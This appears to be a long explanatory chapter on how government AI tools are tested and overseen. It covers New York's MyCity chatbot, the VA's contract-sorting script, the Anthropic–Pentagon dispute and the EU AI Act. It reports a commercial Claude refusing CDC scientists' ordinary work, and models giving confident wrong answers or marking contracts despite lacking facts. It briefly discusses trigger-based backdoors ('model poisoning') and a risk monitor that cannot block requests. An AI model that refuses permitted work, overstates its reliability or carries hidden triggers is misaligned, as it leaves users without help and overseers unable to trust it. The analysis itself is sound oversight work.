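By 2026 commercial models were already answering questions about classified material, mostly by retrieving documents. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data.

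Under the plan, models would be trained in data centres approved for secret work, each with its own copy of a model. The Defense Department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with security clearances might occasionally see it. The department planned to start by testing how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The report described only a plan, so there were no results to assess.

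Secret documents are harder to protect when a model is trained on them than when they are only supplied to it for reference. An agency can withhold a supplied document from an official who isn't cleared to read it, or delete it from the library. Once a model has trained on an intelligence report, parts of the report may be recoverable from its weights, and there is no reliable way to limit which users can extract them. The simplest precaution would be to restrict the whole model to people cleared for everything in its training data, which would make it less useful.

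Like any other fine-tuning, such training would also make the original developer's test results out of date. A developer with cleared staff inside the facility could run the tests again on the new weights, which Meta could not do with ChatBIT. Perplexity's experience suggests that the staff should test the exact version the military will use, after any compression. People outside the company and the Pentagon might still not see the results.

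## Two government tools built without retraining

An agency can get harmful results from a model that nobody has retrained. New York City connected a model to a library of web pages and offered it to business owners, and some of its advice would have led them to break the law. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an engineer instructed a model to pick out contracts the department could cancel, and it picked some that hospitals needed. Both tools ran on OpenAI's commercial models, and there is no sign that anyone fine-tuned them. The faults came from the documents, the instructions and the choice of task.

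### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York launched the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, a website meant to bring city services together. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the New York City Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, on subjects including complying with regulations and avoiding fines. The office announced in the same press release that the city would develop a framework for evaluating AI tools, so the chatbot was answering the public before that framework existed.

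New York City agencies have to report their algorithmic tools every year. According to the city Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024), the chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's cloud, and the contractor Nuvalence set it up. The chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", but the city's entry lists no training data apart from the vendor's own and describes answers with references based on the city's material. That sounds like document retrieval, so the word "trained" probably gave users too much confidence.

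In March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, published the results of its own tests of the chatbot in an article since republished as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). The reporters asked questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. Rosalind Black, housing director at Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation, then tried the chatbot herself and found the errors about lockouts and rent.

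| What the chatbot told users | What the law required |
|---|---|
| Landlords need not accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers | Landlords may not turn tenants away because of where their income comes from, except in some small buildings that the owner or the owner's family lives in |
| A landlord may lock out a tenant | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| There is no limit on residential rent | Limits apply to the city's many rent-stabilised homes |
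| A restaurant may refuse cash | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it |
| An employer may take workers' tips | Employers may not, though they can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage |
| No rules cover telling staff about schedule changes | Such rules exist |
| A funeral home may conceal its prices | The Federal Trade Commission, a national regulator, forbids this |

The errors also appeared in other languages, and answers to the same question varied. The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer.

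The reporters were looking for errors and did not measure how often they occurred. A city spokesperson replied that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, which may well be true. A chatbot could answer 5,000 questions correctly and still get 500 wrong. Other people found errors too. Andrew Rigie, who leads a trade association for restaurants and bars, had welcomed the MyCity business site in the city's launch announcement. By March 2024, a business owner had alerted him to wrong answers, and he had seen some himself.

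Nobody outside the project can say exactly why the chatbot failed, because the city did not publish the chatbot's instructions or the passages it retrieved. The library may have lacked the relevant rule, the search may have missed it, or the model may have failed to use it. If the model had no relevant passage, it would have answered from its general training. Many parts of the United States let landlords refuse vouchers and shops refuse cash, so an answer could have been right elsewhere but wrong in New York. That can't explain the funeral answer, since the rule on funeral prices applies nationwide. The three possible failures need different repairs, and a new model might not fix any of them.

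### Disclaimers as a safeguard

From the start, a small note on the page warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". It also suggested checking answers against the links provided, but the answers often had no links.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the tool online after the investigation and promised to fix it. The city also made the warning on the page more prominent, labelling the chatbot a beta product and telling users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, according to THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom that worked with The Markup. But the city did not change the chatbot's behaviour to match. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

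The city's technology office cited these warnings in its defence, telling Engadget that the site informed users of potential risks and encouraged them to double-check. But the city had advertised the chatbot as a source of information on how to comply with the law. An owner who used it for that purpose and followed the new warning had to look up every answer, and owners who could easily do that had little need for a chatbot.

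A general warning also does not identify which answers are wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong and all ten sound equally confident, the owner has to check all ten or trust all ten. Wrong answers may also harm people who do not see the warning, such as the tenant whose voucher the landlord refuses.

A disclaimer may make some users more careful, and it is honest to include one, but it could not have made MyCity's answers more accurate. Nobody has published evidence of how many users acted differently because of it.

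Officials had understood the risk. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had led to a lawsuit by giving a customer wrong information about refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said. After the investigation, the mayor's chief adviser compared the city's chatbot to early MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. The comparison would be fairer if the city had tested the chatbot on volunteers who knew the right answers, instead of on people deciding whom to rent to or how to pay their staff.

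### A newer model and wider use

Six months after the launch, Shibu reported in *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* that a separate test by the magazine *Entrepreneur* had found several inaccuracies.

During 2024 the city replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with another released model, GPT-4o, which was more capable and had different weights. The consulting firm EY also took over from Nuvalence that year, according to the city's next annual list, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025). In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to questions about city services in general. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) records that the city added articles from 311, its information line, to the chatbot's library.

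In December 2025 the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in testing more than two years after launch and did not consistently give accurate answers. It may still have made fewer mistakes with the better model.

The annual lists are useful because they let an outsider see when the model changed, but they would not have shown whether the new model worked. In the latest edition, agencies had to report 18 items about each tool, including its vendor, its purpose and the data it used, but none of these was a test result or an error rate.

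Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams, singled out the chatbot in January 2026 while looking for savings. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000 and that the cost of running it was unclear. By then, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. The city had improved some answers and appeared to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4, 2026.

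Press reporting contributed more to this than any test by the city. Almost two years after the first article, a member of Mamdani's transition team who had read the newsrooms' reporting suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money.

### How the city could have tested it

Before the launch, Kim's department could have asked the city officials who handle consumer, labour and housing rules to write 20 questions on each subject, with the correct answers. Putting each of the 60 questions to the finished chatbot ten times would have produced 600 answers, which one person could have marked in ten hours at a minute per answer.

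The repetition matters because the chatbot gave different answers to the same question. A tester who asked about vouchers only once and got the correct answer would have missed the error. The testers should also have asked some questions in other languages and saved the passages that the search retrieved for each answer. If the 2020 law on cash never appeared among those passages, for example, the fault would be in the library or the search, and engineers could fix it without changing the model.

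Nuvalence could have run the same test with the city's list of answers, and EY could have done so after the model changed and again after the 311 articles were added. Microsoft could have run the questions but would have needed the city's help to mark the replies. The city also had users' real questions, which it said it would review to improve the answers. It said it would otherwise delete the data within 30 days. It has not published the results of those reviews.

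### The script that marked contracts as "munchable"

The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and depends on private companies for much of the work that supports them. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then under Elon Musk, sent software engineer Sahil Lavingia to the VA. Lavingia had run an online sales company but had no background in health care or government. He started on March 17, 2025, and wrote the first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code.

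The tool was a script, a short program that sent the text of each contract to an OpenAI model along with written instructions. It labelled a contract "munchable" if, under those instructions, the VA seemed able to do without it. Lavingia put a version of the script online later that month. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the list of marked contracts, showed them to half a dozen specialists in AI and government purchasing, and published its findings in June 2025. As a result, outsiders can trace the script's mistakes to particular lines, which they cannot do for MyCity.

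The script first cut each document to its opening 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words, so the model never received the rest. The first few pages of a government contract contain mostly summary information. Other OpenAI models could already take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

The model then processed the shortened text twice, first to extract basic facts, such as the contract's number and total value, and then to classify the contract as munchable or not. The same standing instructions preceded both passes, so the model received guidance on what to cancel even when it was only supposed to extract facts. Specialists told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions like these can confuse a model.

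### Invented values

The most obvious error came in the first pass, when the model listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the script had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model extracted an unrelated number from the page.

These figures did not have to come from a model, because public databases such as USASpending already list the correct ones. The error would also have been easy to catch, since 1,100 contracts at $34 million each total $37.4 billion, and anyone who sorted the results by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times in a row. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors.

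### Judgements without the facts

The second pass was harder, because the instructions asked for judgements that the opening pages could not support.

| What the model had to judge | What it would have needed |
|---|---|
| Whether a contract directly supported patient care | A description of what hospitals need in order to treat patients, and the rest of the contract |
| Whether VA employees could do the work instead | Information on their skills and availability, including the effect of a hiring freeze |
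| Whether the price was reasonable | Prices for comparable work |
| Whether it concerned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | A definition of DEI, and the pages where such details appear |

The first two judgements caused most of the harm. Nearly every explanation the model gave included some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and a third included the claim that the VA could do the work itself. The instructions listed kinds of work that staff could supposedly take over easily, and the model marked more than 500 contracts for that reason. When ProPublica asked about this list, Lavingia conceded that outside companies might do some of the jobs better, and that the VA could not hire people because of the freeze.

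Several contracts for internet service at VA offices show how the rule worked. The model correctly identified them as covering internet connections, which it described as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". This was a reasonable reading of the instructions, but it is a bad reason to disconnect an office. Showing the model the whole contract would not have helped, because it had to be told that a hospital system also needs internet access, record-keeping and a way to buy things. The script also marked a core part of the VA's purchasing system.

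The missing pages mattered more for a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model found none of the requested facts and entered "not found" in every field. It then marked the contract anyway, on the assumption that it covered administrative or support services. The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The script treated missing information as a reason to cancel, when it could have returned the contract to a person with a note that the model could not classify it.

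ProPublica also found that every clarification in the instructions that responded to an earlier mistake dealt with contracts the model had failed to mark for cancellation. Lavingia said that one passage probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that the tool was not aggressive enough. Correcting only the missed cancellations makes the model mark more contracts each time, including more that it should leave alone.

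### Human review of the list

The script marked more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia put them at the top of a list, with the others below, and passed the list to VA employees. He said nobody terminated a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said, comparing reliance on the tool to driving into a lake because a map app directed you there.

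VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff examined each decision several times. He said the department would not cancel services for veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a plan to replace them.

Using a model for a rough first sort is reasonable if the people who receive the list have time to check it. At half an hour per contract, checking 2,000 contracts would take 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for a team of ten. Some employees said that, before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given them only a few hours to justify keeping a service. One internal email from that period limited the justification to 255 characters, about two sentences. ProPublica did not establish whether the same limits applied to the script's list. Many staff said they could not see who made the final decisions.

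It is also unclear how much the script influenced those decisions. VA officials said they had ended nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the script's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research and another to analyse blood samples for a VA study. The VA might have cancelled some of them without the script, but it published too little to show whether it would have. It would not tell reporters whether it planned to keep using the script. ProPublica later reported that senators had questioned the department's use of AI on contracts.

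### How the VA could have tested it

Before anyone used the list, the VA could have tested the script on 100 contracts that its staff knew well. Contracting officers would have chosen them with advice from nurses, engineers and building managers, then decided which ones the VA needed before seeing the model's answers. The set would have needed to include internet service and equipment maintenance as well as contracts that the staff considered wasteful. Federal rules call for testing before high-impact uses of AI, but this test would have been sensible for any tool of this kind.

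Running the script twice, once on the opening pages and once on the full text in sections, would have distinguished the effects of the two main faults. The cut-off was to blame if the ceiling lifts moved to the "keep" pile when the model saw the whole contract, and the instructions were to blame if the internet service stayed on the "munchable" pile.

Lavingia could have checked the dollar values himself using public data. He would have needed help judging the contracts, and the VA employees who could do that were the ones receiving the finished list. Even a small check of that list would have been worthwhile, because if a tenth of the marked contracts were mistakes, a random sample of 50 would have contained at least one mistake more than 99% of the time.

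Reporters did a version of this from outside the agency. They told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that they looked up contracts on public websites to confirm the cancellations, then tried to speak to people who knew what the work involved. The VA could have asked its own employees what the work involved before it cancelled any contracts.

### Why a general test would have missed both faults

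A refusal test would not have revealed a problem with either tool, because a landlord asking which tenants the law protects and an official asking for help sorting contracts are not making harmful requests. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had refused to discuss housing vouchers at all, a developer would probably have counted that as a fault.

A general capability test would have been little better. A test on American law might have included a question or two about New York, too few to affect the score, just as a handful of eligibility questions barely affected the benefits assistant's overall result. It would also have tested the model without the city's library. For the VA script, a reading test might have shown that the model could find a fact in a document, but not what would happen when an engineer cut off the page containing that fact, or whether a hospital could manage without its ceiling lifts.

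A developer could have tested in advance whether its model indicates when it lacks the information to answer. Some general tests measure this, and a poor score would have been a warning to both projects. But how often a failure to do so causes harm depends on how often information is missing. Lavingia's script kept only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which OpenAI could not have known when it released the model.

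## Claude on classified military networks

Reporters could trace the VA script's mistakes because they had obtained its code. On a classified network, almost nobody outside the government can check how officials configure or use a model. Even Anthropic, the company that trained Claude, cannot check this for Claude.

Most of what the public knows about this arrangement comes from two lawsuits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for every lawful purpose. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, so both sides had to tell judges how the military runs Claude and who can change it.

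The most complete account is an August 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She took many of the technical facts from declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. However, the government could have contradicted them with evidence from its own networks and did not.

### What Anthropic could see and change

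US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which Anthropic supplies through other companies' platforms. After handing over a finished model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the department's prompts.

The weights stay the same while the model is in use, so updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model. Before a new model is deployed, the department and outside cloud providers test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with reference results and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

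Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave well, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The second protection is much weaker on Claude Gov, where a monitor records a risk score for prompts but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Suppose an official asks Claude Gov to compile files on 10,000 Americans who attended a protest. The monitor might record a high score, but the model would still answer unless its training led it to refuse. The usage policy prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, but Lin found that Anthropic could enforce the policy only as a contract. Anthropic would first have to learn of the request from someone inside the government or a contractor. Lin did not say who, if anyone, reads the risk scores.

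| | Anthropic | The department and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Training of each version | Carries it out | Receive the finished model |
| Tests before the military uses a version | Answers feedback | Run the tests and approve the model |
| Prompts and answers | Cannot see them | Hold them on their own systems |
| Risk scores | Cannot see them | The system records them |
| The version in use | Cannot change it or switch it off | Decide when to replace it |
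| Limits on use | Writes them into the contract | Decide in practice whether to follow them |

### Refusals at the CDC

A government customer can also receive the wrong version of a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government so that the CDC could use the model.

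Lin did not describe the refused prompts. A reasonable guess is that they were about dangerous diseases, because developers train public models to be careful with such questions and CDC scientists ask them as part of their work. The same refusals might have counted as successes in a pre-release review, where testers have to consider that a user may have bad intentions. The problem arose because the model reached users whose ordinary work resembles what it was trained to avoid, and it did not require any change to the weights.

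Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode in their case against Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of bad faith. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the repair.

Users were also likely to report the CDC's problem, because it kept scientists from getting answers. But an official who gets a useful answer to a request that the usage policy forbids has little reason to tell Anthropic.

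### From a contract clause to a ban

The department operated under Anthropic's usage policy for about two years. By January 2026, the department's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that attack without a person deciding to). While those prohibitions were in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

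The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals opinion at length, press reports in the court file said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the company would let its software keep working.

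Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use of its tools. Lin could not tell from the file whether the Anthropic executive who asked the question had been worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

The question to Palantir is weak evidence that Anthropic was following the operation through its model, because a company can hear about a military use from a contractor or the news without seeing any prompts. A company that could read the prompts would also have had less need to ask.

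On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, a phrase similar to one in the government's draft purchasing clause. He met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's wording. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

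Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose such a broad ban.

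The order affected agencies that had no part in the dispute. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, told staff it would disable Claude. A Food and Drug Administration contractor replaced Claude with a competitor's model, so any tests it had run with Claude no longer applied.

On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract.

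### Fitness for use and control of operations

Anthropic's best argument for its proposed limits was that it knew how Claude fails. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess military operations. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be.

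A model can be good enough for one military task and unfit for another at the same failure rate. Suppose a model mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one in 1 of every 1,000 images. If it sorts 5,000 images a week for analysts, it will make about five such mistakes a week. The analysts may catch four of them, but nobody would catch any if a weapon acted directly on the model's answers.

Anthropic's case on surveillance was more mixed. The company feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which testing could confirm or refute. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. This may well be true, but a developer has no special authority to decide what the law should permit.

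The two sides agreed that the department should not break the law, but they disagreed about lawful uses that Anthropic would still prohibit. Suppose the law allows an agency to buy commercial records of people's movements. An "all lawful uses" contract would let officials use a model to combine millions of these records into individual profiles, which Anthropic might call mass surveillance.

The department's best argument is that a supplier should not decide what vague phrases like "mass surveillance" mean. If it did, a private company could limit operations that elected officials have approved and the law allows. MeriTalk reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in April that operational control belonged to the president and the department, not to a technology company.

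Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic had offered the exception as a way to loosen its limits, but an officer with minutes to decide could not sensibly depend on the company answering a call.

Anthropic answered that the department could buy another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. At the appeals hearing in May, the company's lawyer argued that the department could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs without making a declaration that damaged the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department replied in the San Francisco case that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Claude inside other contractors' products.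 That is a real difficulty in a long supply chain, though Lin noted that Michael's original memo had not mentioned it and that existing rules on subcontractors appeared to cover such risks.

Neither argument depended on Anthropic having a hidden switch. Yet in his four-page memo, the entire written basis for the designation, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. He repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government eventually told the court that Anthropic's access to a model already in use was "not DoW's true concern".

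### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently. This led to two cases, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | Any person, on the appeals court's reading |
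| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down on August 27, 2026 | The judges upheld it 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Lin concluded that Congress had aimed the first law at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, not at open disagreements about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for calling it a risk.

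The government's other actions made its fears harder to believe. Only days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security, he had considered treating it as essential to national security. In April, while the case was under way, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

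The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of a court managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September two of the three judges ruled for the department.

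CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A company that shapes Claude not to do certain things could therefore be a supply-chain risk, whatever its motives. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this turns a defence against foreign spying into a way to pressure American suppliers.

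Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She read the law as covering deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would likewise have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the label.

The two courts disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals majority thought he had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. But the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the definition of risk under her narrower law.

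Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

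For now the second designation stands. Defence contractors cannot use Claude in work for the department, but they can use it elsewhere. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies.

### Dependence on the next version

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority's reasoning did not depend on finding one. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

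The strongest point in the government's favour is that the military relies on training it did not observe every time it moves to a newer model. The department can keep a version it has tested for as long as it likes, but it will fall behind because Anthropic releases new models every few months.

In San Francisco the government called this danger "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into a future version. Lin thought the department's tests were a sufficient answer. Officials decide when to install a new version, and they first test it on the kinds of task they plan to use it for. They had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a hidden change.

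Betley and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger is present, and that result is less reassuring. A developer that used this method to hide something from the Pentagon would have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

But this is true of any developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Anthropic would make the department dependent on another company's training, and a company that planned to interfere in secret would have good reason to sign the "all lawful uses" clause and say nothing. The government can reply that a supplier with public objections to certain uses has a motive to interfere that others lack. That argument is about trust in the supplier, and the department cannot learn anything about a model's weights from whether its developer signed the clause.

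A more likely problem is that a model openly refuses a request at a bad moment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Anthropic cannot shut down a model on the department's network, but a model can decline a request on its own, as the CDC found.

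The department can test for this kind of failure because it knows what its officers will ask. If a new version refuses 1 urgent request in 1,000, testers would probably see a refusal within about 3,000 realistic requests, but they would have to repeat the test for each version. A contract that permits all lawful uses would not remove a refusal trained into the weights.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

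OpenAI announced its own deal with the department at about the time the break with Anthropic became public. In a February 27 memo to staff, which the news site The Information later published, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was a rival who had just lost the department's business, and his remark gives little information about how the layer works.

Unlike a usage policy, a safety layer that checked requests as they arrived and blocked some of them could enforce the limits even on a network that OpenAI could not see. The department would then depend on the layer's settings, and a mistaken block could delay an operation just as a refusal could. If officials could change the settings without telling OpenAI, the company would be in the same position as Anthropic.

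OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in early March that they might think one military operation was good and another bad, but "you don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt, a technology blog critical of the deal, quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC had reviewed. Amodei's public position was similar. In his February 26 statement, he accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

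Altman's remark therefore does not show how the two companies' contracts differ. Anthropic and the department split over whether a supplier could rule out whole categories of use in advance, and an employee's opinion of one raid is irrelevant to that question.

### What each side would need from the other

Anthropic and the department each had part of the information needed to judge whether a use was safe. Sort the department's requests into kinds, as with the benefits assistant. Let $n_k$ be the number of requests of kind $k$, $r_k$ the rate at which the model fails on them, and $c_k$ the average harm from a failure once any human checks have caught what they can. The expected harm is

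$$H = \sum_k n_k \, r_k \, c_k .$$

Anthropic has evidence about failure rates from its own training and tests. It may know, for example, that a model becomes unreliable when an image is partly obscured or when a task takes many steps. It does not know how often the military sets such tasks, or whether a person checks the results. The department knows both and can measure failure rates itself, but it may not think to test obscured images.

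Judging the risk from the five mistaken lorries requires knowing both the failure rate and how the system is used. Anthropic could measure the rate of 1 in 1,000 perfectly and still not know whether analysts check the images or a weapon acts on them, because the rate is the same in both cases. The department could know how the system is used but underestimate the failure rate if its test images were clearer than those from a battlefield.

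Secrecy prevents only some of this exchange. Anthropic can tell cleared officials where a model tends to fail without learning anything about an operation. The department already gives Anthropic feedback from its tests. When the prompt that led to a failure is secret, the department could describe the failure in general terms or recreate it with harmless material.

The risk scores are another possibility, since a count of high scores reveals much less than the prompts behind them. Suppose Claude Gov handled a million prompts a month and the number with high scores for surveillance rose from 20 to 2,000. The cause could be forbidden use, a legitimate new mission, or a monitor that had started giving ordinary work high scores by mistake. Anthropic could not tell which from the count alone, but an independent auditor with clearance to read the prompts might.

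Even a count can be sensitive, because a sudden rise might reveal that an operation was under way. The department could release the figures several months late or combine them across commands. Anthropic still could not stop any use of Claude, but it would have reason to ask whether people were using the model for work that nobody had tested it on.

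## The European rule on who answers for a modified model

Anthropic and the Pentagon tried to settle their responsibilities by contract and ended up in court. The European Union's AI Act assigns many such responsibilities by law, to public authorities as well as companies. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute over Claude. It would apply to the benefits agency if that agency were in Europe.

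### Model providers, system providers and deployers

The Act treats a model separately from the systems people build with it. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. One organisation can be both. If the benefits agency pays a contractor to build an assistant and launches it under the agency's name, the agency is probably the system's provider as well as its deployer.

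| Role | Who has it in the benefits example | Main duties | Duties apply from | Usual supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The original developer | Document the model, inform those who build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The contractor or the agency | Manage risks, check the data, document and test the system, make human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 | A national authority |
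| Deployer of a high-risk system | The agency | Supervise and monitor its use; public bodies must also assess its effects on people's rights and register it | 2 December 2027 | A national authority |

Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must test it (including adversarially), reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of freely licensed open models without systemic risk may be exempt from the documentation duties, so a contractor that downloads one may receive no formal account of its limits.

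Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. An assistant that only tells claimants which form to send is unlikely to be on that list.

### A third of the original training compute

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

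For many large language models, the guidelines give a simple estimate of training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D .$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is there because processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

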